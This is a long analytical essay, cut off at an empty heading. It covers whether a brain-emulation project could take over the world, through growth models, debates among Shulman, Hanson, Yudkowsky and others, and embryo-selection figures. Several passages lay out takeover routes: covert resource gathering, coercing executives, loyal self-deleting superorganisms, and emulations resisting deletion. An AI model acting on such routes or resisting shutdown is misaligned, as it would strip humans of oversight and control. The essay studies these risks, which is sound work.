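So far the two projects have learned nothing from each other. Suppose instead that every discovery reaches the follower after 18 days, because an employee changes jobs or somebody works out how a product was made. The follower is then never more than 18 days behind. With λ at 1, it has at least 95% of the leader's knowledge instead of 80%. With λ at 1.5, its stock of knowledge reaches at least 1,600 by the time the leader's diverges, instead of 72. The leader still pulls away at the end in this second case, and would with any fixed delay in copying, because its research keeps accelerating.

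Like a head start, a delay in copying matters more when the takeoff is short. Shulman pointed out that firms quite often keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armed forces have kept some for much longer. Hanson answered that he had never denied this, and that his claim was that human projects leak to one another far more than early humans leaked to chimpanzees. Both statements can be true, but they don't establish whether leaks would come in time for other projects to catch up.

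Hardware has a stronger effect than a small head start. If the follower has twice the leader's hardware, it catches up after a period equal to the original lead, under three months in the example, whatever the value of λ. If it has 10% more, catching up takes ten times as long. With λ at 1.5, the leader's knowledge diverges before the follower can catch up. The follower would need about 12% more hardware than the leader for its own knowledge to diverge first.

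The same arithmetic can favour the leader. If the leader has ten times the follower's hardware and λ is 1.5, its knowledge diverges by the time the follower's has risen only from 0.8 to 0.96. Even with λ at 0.5, when a head start alone would fade, a tenfold hardware advantage eventually gives the leader a hundred times as much knowledge. A startup that invents emulation could therefore lose to a cloud-computing company with far more hardware that copies it three months later.

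Shulman expected the leader to seek more hardware immediately. A government could give the project much of its country's server capacity, and he thought governments would probably seize a successful private project (see the next section). A firm that stayed hidden could have its emulations produce music, games and books at high speed, sell them online anonymously, and spend the income on computing. It could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives and use promises or threats to gain their support. The firm's plans would work only if the emulations stayed loyal and customers did not question the source of so much good work.

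The economist James Miller, who joined the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, thought rented hardware would make the first brain emulation arrive sooner. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours at off-peak times and use them to prove that emulation works. The emulation might take ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. It would have almost no commercial value, but everyone would know that cheaper and faster emulations were coming.

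That would give rivals years of warning before emulated engineers became cheaper than human ones, which is when Shulman's feedback begins. Miller expected that governments would then spend trillions on their own projects. He feared that the United States and China would each take risks to avoid coming second. Early warning makes a surprise takeover by one small firm less likely, but the eventual leader could still have a large lead.

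### Why Hanson expected a modest lead

Hanson described the race in more detail than Shulman did. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and most of them to fail within a decade. He found it hard to see how the first project could be much more than a year ahead, because he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain and because a success would attract enormous investment to the other projects. Different teams might be the first to make a working emulation, the first to sell one, and the first to make it really cheap.

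Hanson's reasoning rested partly on his view that emulation would need thousands of small improvements, along with good relations with suppliers and regulators. He thought such improvements usually accumulate across a large community, whereas if success depends on one or two brilliant ideas, whoever has them can be far ahead. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and planned to use better tools to make better tools, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

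Sharing discoveries makes a large difference in the power-law model. Suppose ten followers, each with the same knowledge and hardware as the follower in the example, share every discovery and never duplicate one another's work. Together they are equivalent to one follower with ten times the leader's hardware, and they overtake a leader that works in secret after about nine days. Real rivals would share less, since each hopes to win. But a project that hides its discoveries could still lose its lead if its rivals share theirs.

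Hanson also argued that the easy gains would soon run out. The first emulation would probably copy the brain in needless detail, so engineers could cut its cost by several orders of magnitude by leaving things out and checking that it stayed sane. He expected gains after that to be much harder to find. Suppose λ is 1.5 and efficiency can rise to at most a thousand times the leader's starting level. The leader reaches that limit at time 1.8, when the follower's efficiency is about 96 times the same starting level, so the leader has roughly ten times as many emulated researchers. If the unit of time is a year, the follower has just as many less than three months later.

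If this reply is right, the leader's advantage is temporary, and the danger passes if the leader does nothing irreversible while it has ten times the workforce. If there is enough hardware to shorten the unit of time to a month, the advantage lasts only about a week, although the leader's engineers may experience that week as many years. Whether a takeover is possible then depends on how quickly the leader can use its advantage outside its own computers, by making weapons or breaking into other projects' systems.

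Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding how it worked. If they did understand it that well, he said, they could also make it more intelligent. Hanson replied that he meant trimming excess detail from the first version. Shulman asked what would happen if a million copies of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann worked at a thousand times human speed. In one month they would do about 83 million researcher-years of work, which he thought might be enough to build a superhuman AI from scratch. Hanson, who had worked in AI, expected such problems to remain very hard but allowed that an enormously wealthy society might solve them.

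Current AI agents provide some evidence about easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compared an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks the apples it can reach. *An apple picking model for AI R and D*, a post on the same model, estimated very loosely that agents in March 2026 could make about a month's worth of professional progress on an optimisation problem before they got stuck. Adding more agents of the same kind helped much less than adding more people would have. Progress therefore jumped when a better model arrived and then stopped.

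Copies of one emulated engineer might also share the same blind spots, in which case a million of them would do far less work than a million different researchers. Shulman's equation has no term for this. But an emulated engineer could spend subjective decades studying a new field, and a project could scan several people who think differently.

### Whether cheap researchers are really an advantage

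Hanson's main objection to Shulman's equation was that a firm that profits from a product doesn't necessarily become better than other firms at finding new ways to make money. Similarly, a project that is good at making emulations isn't automatically good at making cheaper ones. It can spend its profits on research, but anyone else with money can fund research too.

Yudkowsky objected that this project could use its emulations as the researchers, so whoever had the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research. Hanson answered by pointing to opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by not using a thing in another way. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20,000 a year to run and clients would pay $150,000 for its work. If the project keeps the engineer for its own research, it spends the $20,000 and gives up $130,000 in profit, so the research costs it $150,000, the same price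 at which a rival could rent the engineer.

Yudkowsky said the leader was still buying wholesale while others paid retail. Hanson replied that if firms gained so much by buying from themselves, they would form huge cooperatives to do it. In practice, conglomerates are usually less efficient than separate firms, because their internal prices are clumsy and inflexible.

The opportunity-cost argument holds if the leader is willing to rent its emulations to rivals and has plenty of customers, but neither is certain. Hanson himself thought regulators and customers might take months or years to accept emulations. Until then, the leader would lose few sales by keeping its emulated engineers for research, so they would cost it little more than their hardware. A project that planned to take over would also refuse to rent its best researchers to competitors at any ordinary price.

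Shulman argued that even a firm interested only in profit would have reason to delay selling the technology. Once the firm sold it, others would copy it, because patents and trade secrets give weak protection, and competition would drive prices down. If the firm kept the design to itself and improved it for a while, it would have something much more valuable to sell. Yudkowsky added that many software companies keep their source code private and sell only services. Both points suggest that the leader would try to keep its advantage, though it would also face pressure from investors who wanted their money back.

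Miller raised a separate difficulty in the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, which is that the leading firm's profits may give it no financial advantage. Suppose one firm has cheap emulations and another has a promising design that needs much more time and money. The first firm earns more from each dollar it spends, but the second can borrow as much as it needs if lenders expect it to be profitable eventually.

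Shulman answered that this depends on secure contracts and property rights. Lenders must believe that they will get their money back and that no government will take over the firm. A firm that borrowed to start an intelligence explosion could promise absurdly high interest, but if it succeeded, no court could make it pay, so lenders would have to rely on its honour. This problem applies to leaders and followers alike, so it may limit how much hardware either can buy with borrowed money.

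In the equation, a loan raises the follower's h but not its e. A rival that already has cheap emulations can use borrowed money to overtake the leader, but one still trying to get its first emulation to work has to spend the money on human experts, who are scarce and take years to train. Miller's point is therefore strongest when the leader's rivals are close behind, which is also when a takeover is least likely.

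A follower may also try harder than the leader. *Is AI like disk drives* describes economic studies of technology races in which trailing firms sometimes innovate more than the leader. A project with a profitable emulation might relax while its rivals gamble on a new method. But in those races the winner gains a market, and a leader that expected to gain or lose control of the world would have much less reason to relax.

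### Fast growth that everyone shares

Hanson thought emulations would greatly change the economy. In his talk on *The Age of Em*, he projected future growth from past accelerations. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, and earlier accelerations took less time than the economy had previously taken to double. If this pattern held, a transition lasting ten years or less would occur sometime in the next century or so. The economy would then double roughly every month for a year or two, until something else changed.

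An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year. If one project grew at that rate on its own, a rival a year behind would have little chance of competing with it. Hanson did not reach this conclusion, for two reasons. He measured the leader's advantage of about a year from the first working emulation, which would still be too expensive to change the economy. He also expected the rapid growth to involve many firms and countries, because the leader would need chips, electricity, buildings and customers from the rest of the world.

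He still expected great inequality. The leading project might earn many trillions of dollars, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. Shulman thought even this overestimated how widely the gains would spread. If an emulation could do any job for less than it costs to feed a person, people who lived on wages could no longer earn a living. The gains could then go to hundreds of emulation owners while most of humanity depended on their goodwill, even though no single project controlled the world.

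The disagreement was also about the participants' goals. Hanson accused Shulman and Miller of assuming that everyone would behave as if they were in a total war. He saw emulations as one more technology that lets a firm undercut its competitors, much less suited to conquest than nuclear weapons. Miller replied that people will fight if they have enough to gain. A growth equation cannot settle this dispute, because it describes how much research a project could do but not what it would do with the results.

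### Estimates from AI research

There are no emulated humans whose efficiency we could measure, so the nearest evidence about λ comes from AI, where better software also lets the same hardware do more work, including more research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is doing a growing share of the company's development work and that this is speeding the work up, although AI cannot yet design its own successor without help.

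Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated how many times the efficiency of AI doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, which is the same quantity as λ in the example. The estimate compares the growth of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth of research staff at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency figure is based mainly on the computing needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The resulting λ is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. That range runs from values at which a leader's advantage would fade to values at which it would grow explosively.

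Tadepalli's model also requires AI to become able to do a wide enough range of research tasks, because otherwise humans would slow the work. The efficiency condition held in 56% of his 200,000 simulations, and both conditions held in 49%. The 56% figure is the closer match for emulations, since an emulated researcher could do any intellectual task the original person could. Tadepalli warned that the data are too poor to treat such percentages as real probabilities.

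Tadepalli collected similar estimates from other researchers for comparison. The last column shows each central figure multiplied by 0.7, for a reason explained below.

| What they measured | Central estimate of λ | Range | Estimate × 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI efficiency, mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.75 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.32 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.84 |
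| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.88 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.58 |

Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concluded from evidence of this kind that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, put the chance of acceleration at about 60%. They expected full automation of AI research to speed up software progress about eightfold at first, with a range of twofold to 32-fold. Progress would then either accelerate from that higher speed or gradually slow.

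The data behind these estimates are weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes experts' disagreement to flawed data and models. In Tadepalli's own calculation, the efficiency figures come mainly from 2024 and 2025, while the staff figures go back to late 2022, and estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. Even perfect data would leave some doubt, because Ord showed that if the growth equation need not be a simple power law, nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether growth will eventually diverge.

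The computing needed for experiments may also limit AI progress. Automated researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to run, and Tadepalli left out the computing needed for testing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, fits two models to the same data. In the main model, more thinking can largely make up for a shortage of computing, for instance through better-designed experiments. In the alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of the most important experiments, extra thinking contributes almost nothing unless computing grows with it. The data are therefore consistent with both an intelligence explosion and a complete bottleneck.

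*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes a position between these extremes. It suggests giving thinking a weight of about 0.7 in research and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If physical inputs stay fixed, a tenfold increase in thinking produces only a fivefold increase in effective research. In Shulman's equation, this replaces λ with 0.7λ, so growth accelerates only if λ is above 1.43. Of the five central estimates in the table, only the higher one for language models exceeds 1.43. In the other four cases, the follower would slowly catch up.

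An emulation project might suffer less from this bottleneck, because testing a change to an emulation takes roughly the hardware that runs one researcher, whereas testing a new AI design can require a very large training run. But the project would have less freedom to improve its software. AI developers can start over with a new design, while engineers who want to keep a particular person's mind and values have to preserve most of what they scanned. So λ might be high while the engineers remove needless detail, then fall sharply once they have to change how the mind itself works.

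The leading project's managers would know before anyone else whether the returns to research were rising or falling, because they could record how much hardware an emulation needs after each month of work. They could then judge whether secrecy was worth the lost sales. Rivals and governments would have to guess unless the project shared its records or somebody leaked them.

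## Who would be in charge: the emulated person, the owners or the state?

In Bostrom's 2002 scenario, the emulated person takes control once one project pulls far ahead of its rivals. But an emulation starts out on somebody else's computer. The owners can pause, slow or delete it, and a government can send police to the building. The emulation's advantages are speed and numbers. If a thousand copies run a hundred times faster than a brain, each lives through more than a month while its human managers work an eight-hour day. Who ends up in charge depends largely on whom those copies obey.

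### Copies that stay loyal

If they keep working towards the same ends, a group of copies can run a laboratory, guard a network and negotiate with officials at the same time, which one fast mind cannot do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. The sacrifice is usually deletion, which would happen daily under his scheme.

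The method starts with a saved state, a complete record of the emulation at one moment, for instance when the emulated person is rested and alert. Every copy started from this record begins with the same memories, skills and loyalties. For a short job, the operator starts a copy, lets it finish, deletes it and runs a fresh one on the same hardware. If an engineer does excellent work for three hours a day, running her emulation only in that condition yields eight times as many excellent hours per day. For a longer job, a copy first studies the problem. The operator then saves a new state and divides the rest of the work into short pieces.

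The operator also tests loyalty by putting copies through psychological tests and staged situations while monitoring activity inside the software. The copy that passes the test and the copy that gets the job are identical when they start, so the operator can learn more about the second from the first than an ordinary employer can learn about one recruit from another's behaviour.

Copies of an emulated person diverge as experience changes them, and two copies that spend ten years apart may come to want different things. Shulman proposed that each copy consent to being deleted after a limited time, before its values can drift far, and that a fresh copy from the tested state then replace it. He concluded that any number of copies could share the same motives and work together even where no law binds them.

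Most people would refuse these terms, but Shulman thought that some would accept them because of their beliefs about survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. On such a view, deleting a copy and starting another from last night's save is no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Shulman cited a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people would survive if a machine destroyed their bodies and built identical ones elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought they would die. He noted that the survey asked about a person's successor, whereas a copy facing deletion may leave only sister copies behind. Other volunteers might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death. A project would not need many such people, because it could make many copies of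 one.

Competition could then spread the arrangement. Cheap copying pushes the pay of emulated workers down to roughly the cost of their hardware, so a group that gets slightly more work out of each computer can outbid everyone else for computers. A country that banned self-sacrificing copies might fall behind one that allowed them, and if economies doubled every few weeks, it would have little time to lift the ban.

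Shulman uses a military example to show how superorganisms differ from ordinary people. Two powers each have weapons that would destroy the other in a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Inhabitants who care about their own lives have a strong reason not to attack, because each would face a 90% chance of death. For a superorganism, losing 90% of its members is no worse than the deletions of an ordinary day. If it had a billion members, lost 900 million and then doubled its hardware every month, it would have no rival and would be back to a billion members in a little over three months.

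The example works only if there are exactly two powers. A third could exploit the attacker's weakness once the attacker had only a tenth of its strength left. The attacker must also not care about anything the retaliation would destroy. If its shared aims include the safety of the humans in its territory, it would weigh their deaths as heavily as any other government would.

Within one country, copies of a few saved states could staff the army, the civil service and the police. Shulman imagined up to one copy watching each resident. He pointed out that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or an appalling and permanent dictatorship. Present-day rulers depend on officers and officials who may refuse an order, which is discussed in a later section on past coups.

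Superorganisms could also share power. Shulman described two states that distrust each other and enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams, with members from both ruling lineages. The teams would send only short, public messages, so nobody could hide a code in them, and would be regularly restored to earlier saved versions, so they could not carry off military secrets. More lineages could join until together they formed a singleton. Shulman therefore thought that superorganisms made a singleton with objectionable values more likely but reduced the danger of unrestrained competition, in which emulations might have to give up most of what humans value to survive.

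### Hanson's doubts

Hanson replied in a 2011 blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values are far harder to maintain than Shulman supposed. He argued that smaller systems tend to share values more closely, so the parts of one brain are more alike in their values than the members of a family, and colleagues in a firm more than the citizens of a nation. He saw the same pattern in the evolution of species, where strong loyalty is common in small groups but rare in large ones. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may diverge too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. Shared values also don't guarantee coordination, since two generals who both want to win the war may still send their troops up different hills.

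His most specific objection is that each reset erases what a copy has learned. One copy might spend five years learning patent law while another learns chip design, and there may be no way to merge them into one mind that knows both. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

Shulman's paper contains a partial answer, which is that the operator can save a new state after training. The project keeps the trained patent lawyer on file and runs her in short shifts. But her values could have changed during her five years of training, so the project has to test her again, and do the same for every other speciality. The work of keeping copies loyal grows with the number of different jobs and hardly at all with the number of copies doing the same job. An economy needs thousands of specialities, and many of its workers keep learning about their customers, tools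 and suppliers, as Hanson noted in a later comment on Econlib. A police force needs far fewer specialities, so his objection weakens the idea that superorganisms would run the economy more than the idea that one could control a country by force.

Hanson also thought that contracts, property and trade would give most of these gains at less cost. Before copying, an emulation could agree to live only as long as it can pay for its hardware. Even a superorganism would need property rights to protect it from other lineages, and once a legal system exists, applying it among copies of the same person takes little extra effort. He concluded that Shulman had at most shown that emulated organisations would be somewhat larger than today's, but would have no reason to grow until one covered the world.

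This is a strong reply for an ordinary business, because a court can enforce the contract. But people who plan to overthrow the government can't ask its courts to enforce their agreements, so shared values would be most useful to them, and Hanson's alternative is weakest in their case. A takeover also requires only that enough copies agree for long enough to remove everyone who could stop them, not that all of civilisation share a single set of values.

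In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson questioned whether copies would stay united, pointing out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. But twins have led separate lives for years by the time they fall out over anything important, so they are better evidence about copies with long careers than about copies that have just started work. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could say how quickly copies would diverge, because nobody can measure that until someone runs an emulation.

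### Whether the owners could keep control

A firm that owns the hardware could run the loyalty tests itself and keep only copies loyal to the firm. The economist Bryan Caplan expected this kind of selection in his 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. He asked why anyone would copy typical humans when they could copy humble workaholics with little personal life. He also objected to Hanson's description of biological humans as marginal in an economy of emulations, arguing that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginal if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. He thought emulations would dominate their owners no more than employees dominate shareholders.

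One reader asked whether a small group of owners would then keep all the rewards. Hanson replied that control isn't always so easy, and pointed to how little control stockholders have over public firms. Speed would weaken the owners' control further. If a company's managers were emulations running a hundred times faster than a human brain, they would experience a century between annual shareholder meetings.

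A docile workforce of emulations protects its owners from revolt, but it may work just as obediently for someone who steals it. If the computers running the emulations are insecure, a single dishonest employee could take it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that open development of the technology would make it safer if operators can keep those computers secure, but might make it more dangerous if deep insecurity is unavoidable. They tentatively thought that adequate security might be possible.

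Yudkowsky doubted that emulations would be docile. He thought it historically unrealistic to expect people with normal human drives, who were far faster and more numerous than their owners, to tolerate being traded as property for more than a week. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience that week as about 19 years. He also worried that copies of smart, apparently nice people might all slowly go insane in the same way. An owner who copied all its workers from one person could then lose the whole workforce to a single hidden fault.

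Shulman developed the point in a chapter on "evicting" emulations in the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate. Suppose millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all specialists in the same programming language, work in one company's server farm. A new language replaces it, and copies of another programmer, Bob, know the new language and will do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and the company is about to delete them. Shulman asked whether a close-knit group of millions would submit. They could lobby, strike or fight, and other groups of copies that expect the same fate might join them. He argued that political and military power usually depends more on numbers, ability and access to weapons than on legal ownership.

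Human owners will probably lose their property if emulations won't accept deletion. But if owners can control emulations so completely that whole lineages accept deletion, a project could use the same control to take over the world. Shulman thought that Hanson's peaceful world of rich human investors required this control, but that Hanson ignored its potential use in a takeover.

Hanson answered that people with ordinary personalities have put up with slavery, starvation and mass killing in many poor societies, most of which were not totalitarian. He also suggested ways to prevent revolts. Owners could introduce new versions gradually, so no large group faced eviction at once. They could train members of one lineage for several occupations, so the lineage would outlive any one job. Other copies of the same person could own the hardware and carry out the evictions. Owners could also promise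 obsolete workers an indefinite retirement in a cheap, slow virtual world. If cost is proportional to speed, a thousand retirees running at a thousandth of normal speed cost about as much as one worker running at normal speed.

The retirement offer removes much of the motive for revolt, and it answers the Alice example better than pointing out how much misery people have tolerated. Shulman agreed that such methods could work, but said this supported his argument that effective means of control would exist. Hanson replied that repossessing hardware that hadn't been paid for and checking whether applicants had peaceful work records was far from creating a totalitarian world government. He was right about the milder methods, since pensions and staggered retirements may keep workers content without making them willing to attack anybody. But he had also proposed testing candidates in simulated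 revolts, and a project could use similar tests to find people who will follow illegal orders. Shulman said he had a detailed model of how control of emulations could lead to a singleton, but that explaining it would take several posts. Without that model, his argument shows that some methods of preventing revolt could also help someone seize power, but not how likely a takeover is.

In his book, Hanson also gives a reason for emulations to respect human property. Workers today do not rob retirees, partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system everybody depends on, and partly because the two groups have social ties. Caplan replied that emulations would experience thousands of years in one human year, so even if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, the chance in a single human year would be around 40%.

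Caplan's figure corresponds to about a hundred generations a year, each making an independent decision. If the danger comes instead from the character of the few people whose brains were copied, most of it is present at the start. For example, if there is a 0.5% chance that the whole population is disposed to rob its owners, the risk stays at 0.5% however many generations pass. Caplan did not believe the figure either, because he expected emulations to be docile. He offered it as a consequence of Hanson's assumption that they would be much like ordinary humans.

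Shulman claimed that most genocides of the past hundred years involved murdering and robbing a richer-than-average minority. He offered this as evidence that a wealthy human minority would be in danger, and cited one book in support. Even if the claim is true, it can't be used to estimate the risk, because a list of genocides omits the rich minorities that lived safely.

### Which humans would be the owners

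Caplan treats the owners as humanity in general, but a few hundred people might own nearly everything. Hanson and Hughes (2007), in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, argued by email about a scenario Hanson had published in 1994, which the bioethicist James Hughes had called a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hughes's mutual funds might rise in value, but he expected unaccountable elites to go on deciding his future. Somebody with $50,000 in such a fund could become a millionaire in an emulation boom and still have no say over what the emulations do.

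Hanson denied that he had predicted a ruling elite. He said his scenario was consistent with either concentrated or widely spread ownership, and that he had tried to forecast what would happen without endorsing it. His reply answers the charge but does not explain how power would be distributed. One of Caplan's readers argued on Econlib that even a small group of owners would be harmless, because everyone else would gain if the owners traded with them and be no worse off than before if they refused. This argument holds only if the owners leave other people alone and do not want their land, metals or energy.

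Hughes wanted governments to redistribute wealth from rich to poor and to slow the transition if the economy began to double every couple of weeks. Hanson asked him who the poor would be. A lineage of a million copies, each earning just enough to pay for its hardware, is poor per head but may be rich as a family. Voting raises the same problem. In a country of 100 million voters, a person with 101 million loyal copies would win every election if each copy could vote. If a lineage had only one vote, a million people who had led separate lives for decades would have to share it. Hughes had no firm solution but suggested a legislature with two chambers, one representing personalities and the other bodies. Hanson leaned towards treating copies as separate people because he expected them to diverge quickly, which also made him sceptical of superorganisms.

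Hughes also proposed laws against drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and compared these laws to past bans on serfdom. The laws would not prevent a firm from choosing a very loyal person to scan.

Hanson gave an example of how hard any such law would be to enforce. Suppose an emulation costs $1 a year to run, but the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An emulated businessman who needs 10,000 workers would pay $1 million a year if he obeyed the law, but only $10,000 plus the cost of concealment if he secretly made 10,000 copies of himself, and the copies would have no wish to report him. Inspectors would need to examine every computer that could run emulations efficiently, or estimate how many workers each product requires. They would have to do this in every country, because business would move to any place without the law. Hughes agreed that this meant global governance. Effective protection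 against powerful owners might therefore require a government with more power than any has today.

### Whether a government would take over

Shulman doubted that the firm would keep its independence long enough for shareholders or regulators to matter. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate, he argued that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would nationalise it, using national security law if necessary. Emulations could upset the military balance and push wages below what a human needs to live. In a democracy, they would also force a choice between denying the vote to a new majority and handing power to it. Shulman thought governments were more likely to let private citizens own nuclear missiles than to allow private development of the technology.

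Hanson saw emulation as ordinary cost-saving technology and thought the fear of humans becoming a weak minority mattered only to someone already imagining a war. He accused Shulman of reasoning in a way that could cause such a war, because if each side assumes the other will fight for total control, each has a reason to strike first. Shulman answered that he did not think peace was impossible. He argued that a race for a technology that could let the winner disarm everyone else required either treaties with inspections or trust in the leader's motives, and he preferred treaties.

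Hanson and Shulman were partly arguing about different events. A government could seize a firm without going to war, and officials would only have to believe that the technology was important to national security. So Hanson could be right that war need not follow, and Shulman could also be right that the firm would not stay private. The years of warning that Miller expected would make seizure more likely but would also give the firm time to win political allies or move abroad.

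Miller argued that people will fight if they have enough to gain, and he cited the Yanomamö of the Amazon, among whom, he said, more than a third of men die in warfare. The figure shows that people can be far more violent than citizens of modern states usually are, but it is weak evidence about nuclear powers, which have governments, courts and a great deal to lose.

State seizure would not settle who rules, because somebody inside the government would have to command the project. Shulman sketched a national programme that scans only carefully chosen people, tests their copies for loyalty, regularly resets them to saved versions, and uses them to secure the country against rebellion and extend its power abroad. The tests could select for loyalty to the constitution, to the president or to the official who designed them, and outsiders could find it hard to tell which. An elected government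 that nationalised the firm to stop its owners from becoming dictators could give its own leaders or officials the means to do the same.

Shulman thought that social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians might run such a programme if they feared that a worse group would otherwise run it. They might hope to disarm dictatorships and prevent a wasteful race for resources. He warned that a group with noble intentions could drift from them once it had consolidated global power.

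Hanson expected self-interest to discourage the rich and powerful from destroying people on a whim, as it always has. Shulman replied that rulers have a selfish reason to spare people they can tax or trade with, but that this reason disappears when human labour is worth less than the cost of food. If an elite of 10,000 kept all future resources instead of sharing them equally among ten billion people, each member would get a million times as much. Compassion would still restrain many rulers, and Shulman expected most victors to begin by disarming others, killing only where they thought it necessary to stop a rival. But everyone else's safety would then depend on the rulers' character, and behavioural studies are a better guide to that than economic theory.

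### A second transition, to AI

The winner might not stay in charge for long, because fast emulated researchers could build a superhuman AI. The world might then go through two transitions, first to emulations and then to AI. *Superintelligence 27*, another summary from the reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, gives three reasons why the second transition might be gentler than a direct transition from ordinary humans to AI.

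An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a human brain has an enormous advantage over biological humans, but no speed advantage over emulations that run equally fast. Controlling an AI may also be easier when the controllers are closer to it in ability. Emulation would also extend the lead of the project that was already ahead, so that project might be able to develop AI with little interference.

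An emulation's human values are a less certain advantage. A copy accurate enough to do profitable work might not preserve the original person's concern for others, and a firm that judged its emulations by their output might not notice. Even a perfect copy would have ordinary human faults.

The risk from emulation also has to be combined with the risk from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that going directly to AI carries a 30% risk of disaster, and that having emulations first reduces the risk from AI to 20%. If the transition to emulations has its own 15% risk, the total is 32%, which is worse than going directly. With these figures, emulation helps only if its own risk is below 12.5%. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the arrival of AI safer, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear. He thought emulation looked better to someone who doubted that humans would solve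 the control problem and expected AI to follow soon after emulation in any case.

How soon the second transition came would depend on who had won the first. A superorganism or government without rivals could ban AI research or spend centuries of subjective time on it. Competing powers could not safely wait, because each would fear that another was about to build an AI first. If the AI then obeyed its makers, whoever controlled the emulations would gain still more power. If it did not, the emulated person, the owners and the government would all lose control to it.

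## Measured results: how much intelligence amplification can deliver, and how fast

The disputes over copies, owners and governments all rest on the assumption that somebody can make one mind far more capable than the rest. No method can do that yet, but three are advanced enough to measure. Companies sell embryo selection for intelligence, surgeons have put brain-computer interfaces into dozens of people, and researchers have mapped the whole brain of a fly.

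### Choosing among embryos

In embryo selection, a technician removes a few cells from each embryo and a laboratory reads the DNA. Clinics have tested embryos for missing chromosomes and single-gene disorders for over two decades, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. For a trait such as intelligence, the laboratory combines the effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, and the clinic transfers the embryo with the highest score.

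The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = i(n) × s

where n is the number of embryos, i(n) is how far the best of n random draws usually lies above the average, in standard deviations, and s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos. IQ in the population has a standard deviation of 15. Siblings differ by only half the genetic variance found in the population, as The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains. If a score explains a share v of the differences in ability, then s = 15 × √(v/2). With v at 19%, s is about 4.6 points. The best of ten embryos is usually 1.54 standard deviations above average, so the gain is about 7 points.

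Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, projected a gain of about 4 IQ points from choosing between two embryos and about 24 from choosing among 1,000. Those figures imply a spread of 7.5 points among the embryos, which requires a polygenic score that explains half of all differences in ability, and no score came close to that at the time. Karavani et al. (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, used simulations and data from real families to estimate a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores then available.

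The newest commercial figures lie between the two. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reported that the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a new model in September 2026. The company says the model gives a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. Parents who would otherwise have taken an embryo at random gain half of that gap, or about 7 points. The table compares the three sets of figures in IQ points, using the formula for batch sizes without a published estimate.

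| Embryos | Best embryo, in standard deviations above average | Scores of 2019 | Nucleus's score | Shulman and Bostrom's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5 | 12 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7 | 15 | 24 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain because it helps only if it scores higher than all the earlier ones. After ten embryos, the chance that the next is the best so far is 1 in 11, and after 1,000 it is 1 in 1,001. A second embryo adds 0.56 standard deviations, while the last 500 of 1,000 add only 0.2 in total. A typical IVF treatment produces about five embryos.

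A better score would help more than a few extra embryos, but its benefit is also limited. Nucleus says its score captures about 62% of the common genetic variance in cognitive ability and explains about 19% of the differences in ability itself. A perfect score for the same variants would therefore explain about 31%, and the gain from ten embryos would rise from 7 points to 9. Gwern calculated the same 9-point limit in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, using data available in 2016 and 2017.

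### How far to trust the commercial figures

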